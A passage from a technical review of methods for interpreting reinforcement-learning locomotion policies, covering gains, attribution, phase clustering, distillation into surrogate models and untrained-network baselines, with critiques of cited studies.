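A body's mechanics can also make independent commands look coordinated. In a limb with two joint angles and ten muscles, each muscle's length depends on the two angles, so for small movements the ten length changes are Rθ, where θ holds the two angle changes and R is a 10 × 2 matrix. Suppose each muscle has its own controller, which resists stretching with a command equal to k times that muscle's length change. The ten commands are then kRθ, and two principal components explain all their variance, even though no controller receives information about the other muscles.

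Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, argued that the mechanics of a real limb can produce low-dimensional muscle patterns. According to *Fixed muscle synergies and their potential to improve the intuitive control*, they measured forces on the muscles of a cadaver's arm and hand, used a model to estimate the muscle signals that would result, and found a low-dimensional pattern with PCA, even though a cadaver has no working nervous system to coordinate its muscles. Korol and Gritsenko (2025), in *Control signal dimensionality depends on limb dynamics*, examine the effect of mechanics in human reaching. *The neural origin of muscle synergies* cites evidence from child development for a neural explanation. Newborns have a few basic stepping patterns and gradually add more, which could reflect learning by the nervous system.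 The two explanations can both be partly right. The mechanical explanation means that an artificial policy's low-dimensional actions aren't evidence of a low-dimensional rule inside its network.

Researchers can also change a network's outputs to see which combinations matter. In *Arnold*, An, Chiappa and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for 14 muscle-control tasks, from moving a finger to walking, and probed it by inactivating parts of the space of muscle commands. The synergies were largely specific to each task, and methods based on variance consistently underestimated how many dimensions the control needed. This makes sense because PCA ranks combinations by how much they vary, and a small ankle correction that keeps the body from falling may vary much less than the leg's swing.

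### Gains, as in a classical controller

A gain is the change in an action per unit change in one observation. The gain matrix, or Jacobian, has a row for each actuator and a column for each observation:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂aᵢ / ∂sⱼ

The classical controller u = −x − 2.5v has a position gain of −1 and a velocity gain of −2.5 everywhere within the motor's limits. From these gains and a model of the body, we can predict how the system will move. With a velocity gain of −1 instead of −2.5, for example, the cart would overshoot its target and swing back.

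A network has a different gain matrix at each observation. By the chain rule, this matrix is the slope of f, times W, times the change in hidden activity per unit change in the observation. Standard deep-learning software computes it exactly. The matrix predicts the response only to small changes around that observation. Gains also depend on the units of measurement. If the cart's position typically varies by 1 and its velocity by 0.1, position accounts for more of the variation in the command, although its gain is smaller.

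Without access to the network, a researcher can estimate gains from logged data. *Behavioral Denoising* (2026) shows that the slope of a least-squares fit of actions on observations equals the gain matrix exactly if the controller is linear (or linear plus a constant), and approximates the local gradient if the controller is smooth and the data come from a small neighbourhood. The observations have to vary independently enough, and good controllers often prevent that. In the later part of the cart's trip, its velocity is very nearly −x/2, so the command is −x + 1.25x = 0.25x. Fitting the command to position alone gives a gain of +0.25, as if the controller pushed the cart away from the target, although the true gain on position is −1. Adding velocity to the fit hardly helps, because the two inputs carry almost the same information in that stretch of data.

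Even an accurate gain describes only one decision, not the feedback that arises as the policy's actions move the body and change its later inputs. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Training with noisy object positions made the policies rely less on the position reading, because the arm's posture in the demonstrations also indicated where the object was. On one task, policies trained with 12 millimetres of noise responded to the reading only 23% as strongly as policies trained without noise. Yet in all 15 policies that passed the study's entry checks, a constant error in the reading shifted the gripper's final aim by more than the measured gain implied. When the policy drives the arm, each decision moves it slightly towards the wrong place, and the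 arm's posture then supports the wrong reading.

Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, built a policy whose gains are easy to read. It makes a simulated humanoid with 28 joints copy recorded movements. At each step, a network takes only the recorded movement as input and outputs a gain matrix K and a command k. The action is Ks + k plus the recorded joint angles, where s is the current state of the body. Because neither K nor k depends on s, K is exactly the Jacobian of the action with respect to the state, and for a fixed movement the whole policy is a timed sequence of classical linear controllers.

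Xie and colleagues also penalised the squared size of the Jacobian during training, and they tested the same penalty on an ordinary network. There, it cut the share of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz from 8.8% to 2.1% for walking and from 27.1% to 5.6% for a table-tennis footwork drill. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to fit the rapid random signals it uses for exploration. High gains in a policy trained without such a penalty may therefore be a by-product of training and unnecessary for the task.

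To find how many combinations of actuators the corrections needed, they then applied singular value decomposition to each K, kept only the strongest pairs of patterns, and ran the simplified controller. The humanoid walked as well with 14 pairs as with all 28, and still walked, though less well, with two. The number could be reduced to 18 for the footwork drill, 20 for a backflip and 22 for a cartwheel. Unlike PCA on logged actions, this procedure tests whether the body still performs the movement. The counts describe only the feedback, because k and the recorded joint angles are separate from K.

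### Gains that vanish near the limits

Squashing the output changes the gains. If the cart's policy is a = tanh(−x − 2.5v), the gains are −(1 − a²) on position and −2.5(1 − a²) on velocity, because the slope of tanh is 1 − a².

| Cart at rest at | Command | Gain on position | Gain on velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 |
| x = 1 | −0.76 | −0.42 | −1.05 |
| x = 2 | −0.96 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
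| x = 4 | −0.999 | −0.001 | −0.003 |

A cart at rest gets no push at x = 0, so its push at x = 2 is due entirely to its position. Yet the gain on position at x = 2 is only 7% of its value at the origin. A researcher who used gradients to measure importance would conclude that position matters least where it produces the strongest commands.

A hard clip makes this worse, because the gain beyond the limit is exactly zero. In He and colleagues' clipped leg policy, 82% of the action means lay outside the range, so a gradient taken through the clip would be zero for most commands. To protect the measurement from this problem, Malili excluded every situation in which the noise-free policy's command reached 0.8 on a normalised scale, but this also removed the situations in which the policy acts most forcefully.

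It often helps to compute the gains of the latent action as well. For the cart they are −1 and −2.5 everywhere, which recovers the formula. The executed-action gains still correctly describe what the body receives, since a small sensor error at x = 4 makes almost no difference to the push.

### Attributing an action to its inputs

Integrated gradients is an attribution method designed to avoid this problem. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a chosen baseline to the observation, then multiplies each input's average gradient by that input's change from the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the policy's outputs at the observation and the baseline. For the cart at rest at x = 2 with a baseline of zero, position receives −0.96 and velocity receives 0.

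The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a cart at rest at x = 3, position receives +0.03, because the push is slightly weaker at x = 2 than at x = 3. Both figures are correct, but they measure differences from different baselines. In a policy with normalised observations, a baseline of zero is the average observation, which may be a posture the body never takes.

*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to policies that made a simulated four-legged robot recover its balance, trot or bound. The policies received 64 numbers covering nine kinds of feedback. With a baseline of zero, four kinds accounted for about 80% of the importance: joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity. When Yu and colleagues included the clock signal, it accounted for 28% of the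 importance for trotting and 38% for bounding, more than any single kind of feedback.

The 80% figure depends partly on how Yu and colleagues processed the attributions. Before adding them up over time, they subtracted the overall average from each one and set negative results to zero. If four inputs had raw attributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1, this step would raise the first one's share from 50% to 83% but still leave it ranked first, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

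Yu and colleagues checked the ranking by training new policies with only the key inputs. These policies reached 94.7% of the full policies' performance for balance recovery, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding. Trotting and bounding policies given only less important inputs reached 11.7% and 5.9% of the full policies' forward speed. This is good evidence that the key inputs are enough for the task, although the key-input policies also started their training episodes from specially chosen poses. It is weaker evidence about the original policies, because a retrained network can learn to use different inputs. Many inputs are correlated, so a new policy can often get from one sensor the information that the old policy took from another. A claim about the original network needs tests on that network, such as altering its inputs, and a comparison of its attributions with those from randomised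 weights.

### One linear controller per region

In a network whose hidden units are all ReLUs, each unit either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the latent mean is a linear function of the observation plus a constant. The observation space therefore divides into regions, each with its own fixed gain matrix. For example, u = −max(0, x) + 0.2 max(0, −x) has a gain of −1 for positive x and −0.2 for negative x. Control engineers build similar controllers by hand when they switch between sets of gains for different operating conditions.

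If a trained policy used only a few regions, a researcher could read it as a short list of linear controllers. Cohan and colleagues measured how finely training divides the space. They used PPO to train 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, on four simulated bodies. They trained each combination for two million steps with five random seeds. They drew straight lines between successive observations in an episode and counted the crossings from one region to another. To get a density, they divided this count by the number of hidden units and the path's length.

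On the simulated "cheetah", training made the regions only moderately finer along the finished policy's path, although finer regions would allow more precise control there. Cohan and colleagues counted the border crossings along this path for earlier versions of the network. The count rose by about 50% over the whole of training, so roughly two thirds of the crossings were already there when the weights were random. Along the paths that each version of the policy took itself, the density of crossings fell during training. Those paths crossed more borders as the body learned to move, but their length grew proportionally more.

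On paths produced by random actions, the density fell slightly during training but stayed in the same range as on the finished policy's path. SAC gave very different densities early in training, but by the end its densities on and off the policy's path were also similar. For a simulated moon lander, whose task isn't cyclic like walking, the density along the final path showed the same gradual increase. Networks that learned to copy the trained cheetah policies had fewer crossings and no general increase, though they also started from different initial weights. Cohan and colleagues conclude that the policies' complexity doesn't come mainly from extra regions around the paths they follow.

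Counting crossings gives every border the same weight, whether the gains change by 1% or reverse sign. One linear rule effectively controls a path through a hundred regions with nearly equal gains, but crossing a single border may switch the policy from pushing to braking. Xie and colleagues note that the regions of unregularised policies are usually too fine to manage, so a reader would first have to merge those with similar gains.

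## How can a strategy be described from sequences of actions?

A gain matrix describes one decision, but a stride takes many, and the same torque has different effects at different points in the stride. Pushing the thigh backward drives the body forward if the foot is on the ground, but if the foot is in the air, it only swings the leg. A rule such as "land on the front leg, then pull the back leg in" specifies the order of events, which neither a histogram nor a gain matrix contains.

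### Frequencies in the command signal

A Fourier transform splits a recorded command signal into sine waves of different frequencies, and the signal's spectrum lists the amplitude of each. A leg that swings twice a second produces a peak at 2 Hz, and a command that switches rapidly between its limits adds amplitude at high frequencies.

It is tempting to report only the highest peak. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found this misleading for neural networks, whose commands sometimes have no distinct peak but sizeable amplitudes across the whole spectrum. They proposed a smoothness score that uses every component:

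Sm = (2 / (n · fₛ)) · Σ Mᵢfᵢ

Here fₛ is the number of commands per second, n is the number of frequency components, and Mᵢ and fᵢ are the amplitude and frequency of component i. Lower scores mean smoother commands. Suppose a controller issues 50 commands a second and the transform gives 25 components, from 1 to 25 Hz. A pure 2 Hz wave of amplitude 1 scores 0.0032. Adding a 20 Hz wave of amplitude 0.2 triples the score to 0.0096, although the largest component is still at 2 Hz. The score also depends on the size of the commands, so halving every command halves the score without changing the frequencies.

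A policy's actions can contain high frequencies that the task doesn't require. In one test by Mysore and colleagues, the controller received its distance from a goal, and each command moved it by exactly the commanded amount, so the best command was the distance itself. The test had no inertia or sensor noise. TD3 still learned a policy close to an on-off switch, which kept oscillating around the goal, and the other algorithms behaved similarly.

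Their remedy, conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS), adds two penalties to training, one on the difference between successive actions and one on the difference between the actions for an observation and for a slightly altered copy of it. The second penalty discourages large gains. On a simulated ant, PPO policies trained with CAPS scored 0.0016 instead of 0.0061 and earned an average return of 4,257 instead of 3,735, so the task evidently didn't require most of the high-frequency content. But CAPS trains new policies, so the original ones may still have depended on theirs. When Mysore and colleagues instead filtered the output of a finished controller, some filters caused overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. They suggest that a filter changes how the body responds, and the network has only trained with the unfiltered response.

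Smoothness also varies with the algorithm. On a pendulum task, DDPG and TD3 had smoothness scores of 0.048 and 0.044, while SAC and PPO both scored about 0.009. Despite its low score, PPO performed much worse than the other three, with a return of −669 compared with their −140 to −153.

On a real quadrotor, an earlier controller with an elaborate reward scored 0.0043 and drew 22.9 amps. CAPS policies scored 0.00016 and drew 4.9 amps, though they tracked the pilot's commands less accurately. The penalty on successive actions alone gave 0.0011, and the penalty on sensitivity alone gave 0.00037, which suggests that much of the roughness came from large gains amplifying small changes in the sensor readings. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) nevertheless keeps only the penalty on successive actions, because of its stronger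 influence in the CAPS experiments.

A list of amplitudes doesn't show when actions happen. For example, swapping the two opposite one-second pushes that bring the cart to its target sends the cart the wrong way, but every amplitude stays the same because the swap only reverses the sign of the signal. When a policy controls several legs, the spectrum of each joint also omits the timing between legs. A trot, which moves diagonal pairs of legs together, can have the same spectrum at every joint as a bound, which moves the two front legs together.

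### Sorting steps into phases

Biomechanists divide walking into phases, such as stance, when a foot is on the ground, and swing, when it is in the air. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (March 2026), Yasui, Matsuki and Sato looked for such phases in the movement of a policy trained with TD3 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional simulated runner with 17 observations and six joint torques. The policy's average return was about 9,668, close to the roughly 10,000 in the paper that introduced TD3. They recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps each.

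The researchers first reduced the 17 observed numbers to two with UMAP, a method that places similar observations close together on a flat map. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges groups of nearby points. It can stop at any number of groups, so they tried every number from 2 to 20 and chose the one that made the next group most predictable from the current one. Their measure of unpredictability was the conditional entropy

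H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of steps in group i, and pᵢⱼ is the share of those steps that lead to group j. A group that always leads to the same next group adds nothing to H. A group that leads to two others equally often adds log 2, about 0.69, times its share of the steps. The entropy was lowest with ten groups, which Yasui and colleagues call phases.

| Phase | What the body does | Steps | Usual next phase |
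|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | is in the air, legs extended | 764 | 1 (74%) |
| 1 | lands on the front leg | 622 | 2 (98%) |
| 2 | pulls the back leg in | 645 | 3 (95%) |
| 3 | pulls the back leg in | 621 | 4 (98%) |
| 4 | leans backward | 615 | 5 (87%) |
| 5 | rises into the air | 546 | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) |
| 6 | is in the air, leaning further back | 260 | 7 (79%) |
| 7 | lands on the back leg or both | 251 | 8 (almost 100%) |
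| 8 | rises | 324 | 9 (92%) |
| 9 | rises | 352 | 0 (76%) |

The phases form two loops that split at phase 5. Of its 546 steps, 276 led straight back to phase 0, and 244 led to phase 6 and the longer loop through phases 7, 8 and 9.

Yasui and colleagues conclude that the policy has internally acquired a phase structure with flexible branching. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they clustered only the observed states of the body, not the network's internal activity. A running body returns to similar postures in every stride regardless of what controls it, so grouping its states will tend to produce a ring of phases. Only about 5% of the steps stayed in the same phase, so a phase here lasts little more than one command in a stride of six or ten.

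The split doesn't have to be a decision either. Each transition count covers only two consecutive steps, so the counts would be much the same if short and long loops alternated regularly. In that case, the policy would have a sixteen-step stride. Yasui and colleagues describe phases 6 to 9 as what happens when the policy fails to get from phase 5 back to phase 0, which sounds more like recovery from a bad jump than a planned alternative.

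### Does pitch velocity decide the next phase?

To explain the actions in each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted a surrogate model called an explainable boosting machine (EBM). For each actuator, it is a sum of curves, one per observation:

a = b + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₇(s₁₇)

A reader can plot each curve to see how one observation changes the action while the others stay the same. R², the share of the variance in the actions that the model accounts for, ranged from 0.61 in phase 1 to 0.90 in phase 5. The researchers attribute the low values to sudden forces at landing, which smooth curves miss, and argue that a model can identify the important inputs without reproducing every torque. They may be right, but they didn't report a test on held-out steps or use the surrogates to control the body. With only 251 steps in phase 7 and 17 curves per actuator, the fit to new steps could be considerably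 worse.

They then fitted separate EBMs to the phase-5 steps that led to phase 0 and to those that led to phase 6. In both models, the torques on the back shin and front foot depended on the torso's pitch and the front thigh angle. Pitch velocity (the speed at which the torso tips) contributed noticeably more in the steps that led to phase 6. Yasui and colleagues infer that the policy switches between the loops according to this velocity.

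A single unchanging rule could produce the same difference. Suppose the policy always changes the shin torque by 0.1 per unit of pitch velocity. If pitch velocity varies by 1 unit in one set of steps and by 3 in the other, its average contribution will be about three times as large in the second set. Such a difference is likely because a torso that tips back quickly at take-off will lean further back in the air almost regardless of what the legs do. The researchers also rescaled each heatmap of contributions by its own minimum and maximum, so an input can look stronger just because the strongest input has weakened. A better test would change only the policy's reading of pitch velocity during phase 5 and check whether the body enters the other loop.

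### Ant, Walker2D and a new score

The method didn't transfer well to other bodies. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (May 2026) reported that it gave no consistent phases for Ant, which has four legs, or Walker2D, which has two. One suspected cause was that the method grouped steps with similar postures even when what followed them differed. The entropy measure also favours groups in which the body stays for a long time, because the next group is then usually the same as the current one and so is easy to predict.

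The researchers therefore clustered each step by its observation and action together with the next observation and action. They also replaced the entropy with a score called external concentration:

C = Σᵢ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢᵢ) · maxⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢⱼ

The factor 1 − pᵢᵢ is the share of steps that leave group i, and the last factor is the share that go to its most common successor. To avoid adding groups for tiny improvements, they rescaled both C and the number of groups to the range 0 to 1 and chose the number of groups with the largest difference between the two.

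The table gives averages over ten random seeds, with the old method first. Rotational regularity measures how consistently the changes of phase circle the centre of the flat map in one direction, and its maximum is 1.

| Body | Number of phases | External concentration | Rotational regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 → 10.3 | 0.174 → 0.462 | 0.371 → 0.670 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.0 → 7.7 | 0.775 → 0.846 | 0.614 → 0.756 |
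| Walker2D | 6.3 → 12.3 | 0.007 → 0.023 | 0.403 → 0.476 |

External concentration (C) isn't an independent measure of the improvement, because the new method used it to choose the number of phases and the old method didn't. Yasui and colleagues also tested their two changes separately. On Walker2D, choosing the number of phases by C raised C from 0.007 to 0.018, while the added features alone raised it only to 0.008. So most of the improvement came from optimizing the same score that was used to evaluate the method. The added features have a similar problem, because each step now shares half of its features with the next, which makes the next group easier to predict regardless of the policy.

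The score also depends heavily on how long phases last. If every phase lasts d steps and always leads to the same next one, both factors equal 1/d and C is 1/d², so a perfectly regular cycle of ten-step phases would score 0.01. Perfectly regular phases of about 12 and 6.6 steps would give Walker2D's two scores. Halving the length of each phase would quadruple C, and the new method nearly doubled the number of phases, so the rise to 0.023 may not reflect clearer structure. The walker could also move regularly despite its low score, because long phases lower C. The new score's standard deviation, 0.025, is larger than the score.

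Rotational regularity is a fairer measure because neither method selected for it. Under the new method, it rose on all three bodies, but its standard deviation was 0.29 for Ant and 0.21 for Walker2D. On HalfCheetah, the old method found ten phases in the March study and an average of 8.0 in the May study, so the exact number isn't very reliable. Neither study repeated its analysis on an untrained network, and the May study fitted no surrogate models.

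For Walker2D, the rendered postures are more informative than the scores. One leg drags almost like a rod while the other pulls in, kicks out and lands. The strategy can be summarized as "drag one leg and push with the other". If that description is right, weakening the dragging leg's motors should matter less than weakening the other leg's.

### Copying the policy into a readable model

Researchers can fit a surrogate to the whole policy instead of one phase, which they call distillation. A trained policy gives an action for any observation, so examples are easy to generate, but choosing the observations is difficult. If they come only from the policy's own episodes, they don't include the postures that the surrogate reaches after its own small mistakes. Dataset aggregation (DAgger) solves this by repeating three steps. The surrogate drives the body, a program records the observations and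 looks up the policy's action for each one, and the surrogate trains on all the examples collected so far.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) added weights to this loop in a method called VIPER. The surrogate is a decision tree, a series of threshold tests that ends in an action. VIPER samples each situation in proportion to how much return the worst action would lose there, so the tree is most accurate where mistakes would lose the most return.

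Their proof that this matters uses a corridor-like task. Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps. The policy walks left to a door and goes through it for a reward of 300, while the reward for reaching the right-hand end is slightly more than 299. A surrogate that always walks left takes the same action as the policy at every step but one, but it misses the door and gets no reward, whereas one that always walks right takes a different action at almost every step and gets over 299.

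For the video game Pong, VIPER needed a decision tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. A tree with three nodes could balance a pole on a cart with two possible pushes. For the simulated half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units would have 5,702 weights and biases for this body, so the tree is hardly compact. Each leaf of an ordinary tree gives one fixed action, so a command that changes gradually needs many leaves. Trees can be large even when the actions come from a fixed list, as in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which uses trees with roughly 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes per agent.

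Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, copied PPO policies for a simulated four-legged robot that walks, trots, paces or bounds. They compared EBMs with gradient boosting machines, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They also tried symbolic regression, which evolves formulas from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. The usual DAgger data gave unstable gaits, so they let the original policy take every nth step and gradually raised n from 1 to 8. Each copy needed ten minutes of simulated movement, while training the original took 205 hours.

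| Surrogate | R² on held-out examples | When it drives the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.96 to 0.99 | stable for whole episodes |
| Boosted trees | 0.95 to 0.99 | stable for whole episodes |
| Formula | 0.66 to 0.73 | fails within a couple of gait cycles |

Six of the ten phase models for HalfCheetah had an R² no higher than that of the formulas that couldn't keep this robot walking. The comparison is rough, because actions vary less within a phase than over a whole stride, so the same error gives a lower R² for a phase model. Still, it suggests that those six models shouldn't count as accurate descriptions of the policy until they have been tested at controlling the robot.

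Even the two successful types of surrogate ranked the inputs differently, so an input's apparent importance depended partly on the choice of surrogate. For most gaits and joints, the boosted trees relied most on a previous command, which the policy also receives as an input. The policy may use the same inputs the surrogates relied on, or those inputs may only be correlated with what it uses.

### Matching actions and matching return

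A smooth rhythm is easy to predict one step ahead, so a high R² is less impressive than it looks. If a joint's command follows a 2 Hz sine wave at 50 commands a second, a model that repeats the previous command has an R² of about 0.94, even on held-out data. If the same model drove the body alone, it would repeat its first command forever.

The cart example has a less obvious failure. The surrogate u = 0.25x almost perfectly matches the commands from late in the cart's trip. But when it controls a cart that starts at rest at x = 1, it pushes the cart away from the target, and the cart reaches x ≈ 3.8 after four time units.

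*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar gap for a tree copied from a TD3 policy. On recorded states, the tree's actions closely track the policy's. When the tree controls the system, its force rapidly reverses direction, while the policy's varies smoothly. Help from the original policy can hide such problems. In Acero and Li's experiments, the pacing formula earned 12% more than the original policy when the two took alternate steps, although the formula couldn't walk alone.

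A student can also earn a good return while agreeing poorly with the original policy, as most of Seyde and colleagues' students that used only extreme commands did. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in video games. A simple regression model agreed with the policy on 82.9% of actions in Ms. Pac-Man but played badly, while a tree with 54.7% agreement in Road Runner scored higher than the original policy.

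Two policies with equal returns can still behave differently. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a neural network, and the tree played a simplified Pong perfectly in their test games. They then checked it mathematically and found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, a case the original network handled correctly. A surrogate can also be unfaithful by outperforming the original policy, as Acero and Li's boosted trees did at walking, where their return was over 10% higher.

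A surrogate therefore needs two separate tests, one of its actions on new observations and one of its return when it controls the body. *ORCAID* (2026) fits readable rules to policies with continuous actions and reports both tests. It also applies the rules to mirror-image situations, where a rule temporarily overrides the policy. If this raises the return, the policy has a weakness in those situations, such as turning better to the left than to the right.

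### Controllers written as programs

Some researchers avoid the problem of fidelity by making the controller itself readable. In *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) evolved formulas directly for control tasks instead of fitting them to a network, and gave them memory variables that change according to differential equations. The formulas performed about as well as black-box policies on a variety of tasks.

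Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, divided the work between a language model and a numerical search. For each simulated body, the language model wrote short Python programs that turn the observation o and the time step t into a list of quantities φ(o, t). For HalfCheetah, the list has 14 entries, including the torso's height, the sum of the back-leg angles, the forward velocity and two clock signals. The search then adjusted a matrix W to raise the return of the controller

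a = clip(W · φ(o, t))

W resembles a gain matrix, but its columns correspond to named quantities instead of raw observations. For HalfCheetah it has only 84 entries. The controller earned a return of 3,959, less than half that of the TD3 policy in the March study, and ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The program is itself the controller, so there is no need to check that the two match. But it doesn't explain how a TD3 network makes HalfCheetah run, since the network and the program may use quite different gaits.

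The fitted weights were mostly larger for terms that describe the body's current state than for the clock signals, so Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the controller doesn't rely mainly on a fixed rhythm. Comparing the weights is reasonable because the program rescales all the terms so that they vary by similar amounts. But the language model chose the clock frequencies, and the search could change only the weights. The clock signals, sin(0.3t) and cos(0.15t), repeat about every 21 and 42 steps. If these periods don't fit the stride, the search would give both signals small weights even if a clock at the right frequency would have helped.

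Even when the whole program is available, the return can give a wrong impression of the movement. Hopper and Humanoid, two other bodies in the study, receive a reward at every step for staying "alive". The hopper's controller had a return of 1,155, but the hopper moved only 1.46 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid's controller had a return of 473, and the humanoid's median displacement was 0.44 metres backwards.

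## What would an untrained or nearly constant network have shown?

Even if three principal components explain most of a trained policy's commands, the same might be true of a network with random weights. Random weights define a fixed function, which is smooth unless the weights are very large, so similar observations give similar actions. Because a body's posture changes little from one step to the next, an untrained network's commands also change gradually.

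Even an untrained network produces correlated actions across actuators, because it computes them all from the same hidden activity. Suppose a body has 17 actuators, its observations vary mainly along three directions, and the network responds roughly linearly over that range. The 17 action means then vary mainly along at most three directions, whatever the weights are, so PCA would find up to three "synergies" that training did not produce.

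### Why an untrained policy moves steadily

Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, worked out how an untrained policy moves a very simple body. The next state depends only on the current state and action, without randomness, and no step is longer than δ. Let c be the first action. If the policy repeated c forever, the state would move along the straight line s₀ + ct. The actual path starts out close to that line:

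|(sₜ − s₀) − ct| ≤ ½ · A · G · δ · t²

G is the most the action can change per unit change in the state, so the policy's gains cannot exceed it. A is the most the next state can change per unit change in the action.

After t steps, the state is at most δt from its start, so the action differs from c by at most Gδt. This pushes the next state at most a further AGδt off the line, and summing these errors over t steps gives the t²/2 in the bound.

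Suppose each action equals the body's displacement, so that A = 1. Suppose also that steps are at most 0.1 long, the first step is 0.1 long, and G is 0.01. After 20 steps, the line is 2 units long and the path is within 0.2 of it. After 200 steps, the line is 20 units long, but the bound is also 20, so the body could be back where it started. In Adamczyk's simulations, networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs produced nearly straight paths over short times.

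A second result describes the whole family of untrained networks. If the hidden layers are very wide, the actions that different random draws of the weights give at any set of observations follow a joint Gaussian distribution, known as a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, so the family as a whole has no preferred direction. Its covariance depends on the architecture. For one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases, the correlation between the actions at two observations depends only on the angle θ between them:

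(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

The correlation between the actions at two observations is 0.985 when the observations are 10 degrees apart, 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. If two successive observations are equally long and 10 degrees apart, knowing one action reduces the standard deviation of the other by 83%, even though the network is untrained.

To study exploration, Adamczyk compared this with a policy that gets new random weights at every step. Each network is as smooth as before, but successive actions come from different networks, so the path becomes a random walk. After 100 steps of length 0.1 in independent directions, such a walk is typically about 1 unit from its start, while a straight path would end 10 units away. Fixed policies often missed a narrow gap in a barrier, those with redrawn weights got through only slowly, and policies that switched from fixed to redrawn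 weights partway did better.

The contrast shows that the commands are steady because the network applies one smooth function for the whole episode. A trained policy does the same, so steady commands don't distinguish it from an untrained one. Comparing it with a network whose weights are redrawn during the episode would be misleading, because the trained policy would look steadier for a reason unrelated to its training.

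All this applies to a toy model in which the same action always moves the state by the same amount, which isn't true of a body with inertia. If an untrained policy outputs about 0.3 for the cart, the cart accelerates and is 2.4 units away after four time units. When small differences in the state grow over time, as they do when a body topples, the error bound grows exponentially. The formula for where a redrawn policy ends up in the long run is also doubtful, because it falls off as 1/rᵈ with distance r in d dimensions, which is too slow for the probabilities to add up to 1. The straight-line result is a good reason to expect patterned behaviour from random weights, but it doesn't predict what an untrained walker would do.

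### How initialisation sets the baseline

How strongly an untrained network responds to its observations depends on its initial weights, especially those of the final layer. In 2020, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the choice of initial weights, which publications rarely mentioned, had a surprisingly large effect on training. They recommended making the final layer's initial weights 100 times smaller, which centres the initial actions on zero and makes them almost independent of the observation. This change alone improved performance on the simulated humanoid by 66%.

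Suppose that, before this scaling, an untrained network's action mean is normally distributed over the observations, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The policy samples with σ = 1 and clips at ±1, and its output biases are zero. Multiplying the final layer by 0.01 has these effects:

| Output of the untrained network | Full-size final layer | Final layer × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
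| Standard deviation of the action mean | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Share of latent-action variance due to the observation | 39% | 0.006% |
| Sampled commands exactly at a limit | 43% | 32% |
| Commands exactly at a limit without sampling | 21% | 0% |

The scaled network hardly responds to its input, yet almost a third of its sampled commands are at a limit. This case is realistic, because the default settings used by Andrychowicz and colleagues combined a scaling of 0.01 with an initial σ of 1 and clipping.

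The scaling also divides every gain by 100, so large gains in a finished policy that started this way must come from training. On a fixed set of observations, though, the latent action means keep the same principal components, the same share of variance for each component and the same correlations between actuators. A surrogate model fitted to them would also have the same R². A nearly constant network can therefore appear to have neat synergies, even though its commands vary by less than 1% of the actuator's range. Reporting the size of the variation along with its structure avoids this mistake.

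Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, compared three algorithms' actions before training under several standard weight initializations. They drew 5,000 cartpole observations from a standard Gaussian and averaged the action distributions of 100 random networks. For TD3, which adds only a little noise, the spread of its actions depended strongly on the initialization. SAC's actions were close to uniform in most cases. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, clips its actions, and most of them were at the limits.

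The difference between SAC and TRPO is mostly due to the squashing. If the mean is 0 and σ is 1, tanh puts 58% of commands in the outer half of the range, compared with 50% for a uniform distribution, while clipping puts 32% exactly at the limits. The averages don't show whether each network uses the whole range or outputs a different, nearly constant command, because either could produce a broad distribution over 100 networks. Anyone who compares a single trained policy with such an average needs to know which of these is the case.

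Initial actions can also affect what training produces. With one common initialisation, some of Rao and colleagues' TD3 runs on the cartpole never learned anything. Filling TD3's memory with 10,000 uniformly random actions before training helped, but not as much as the best initialisation.

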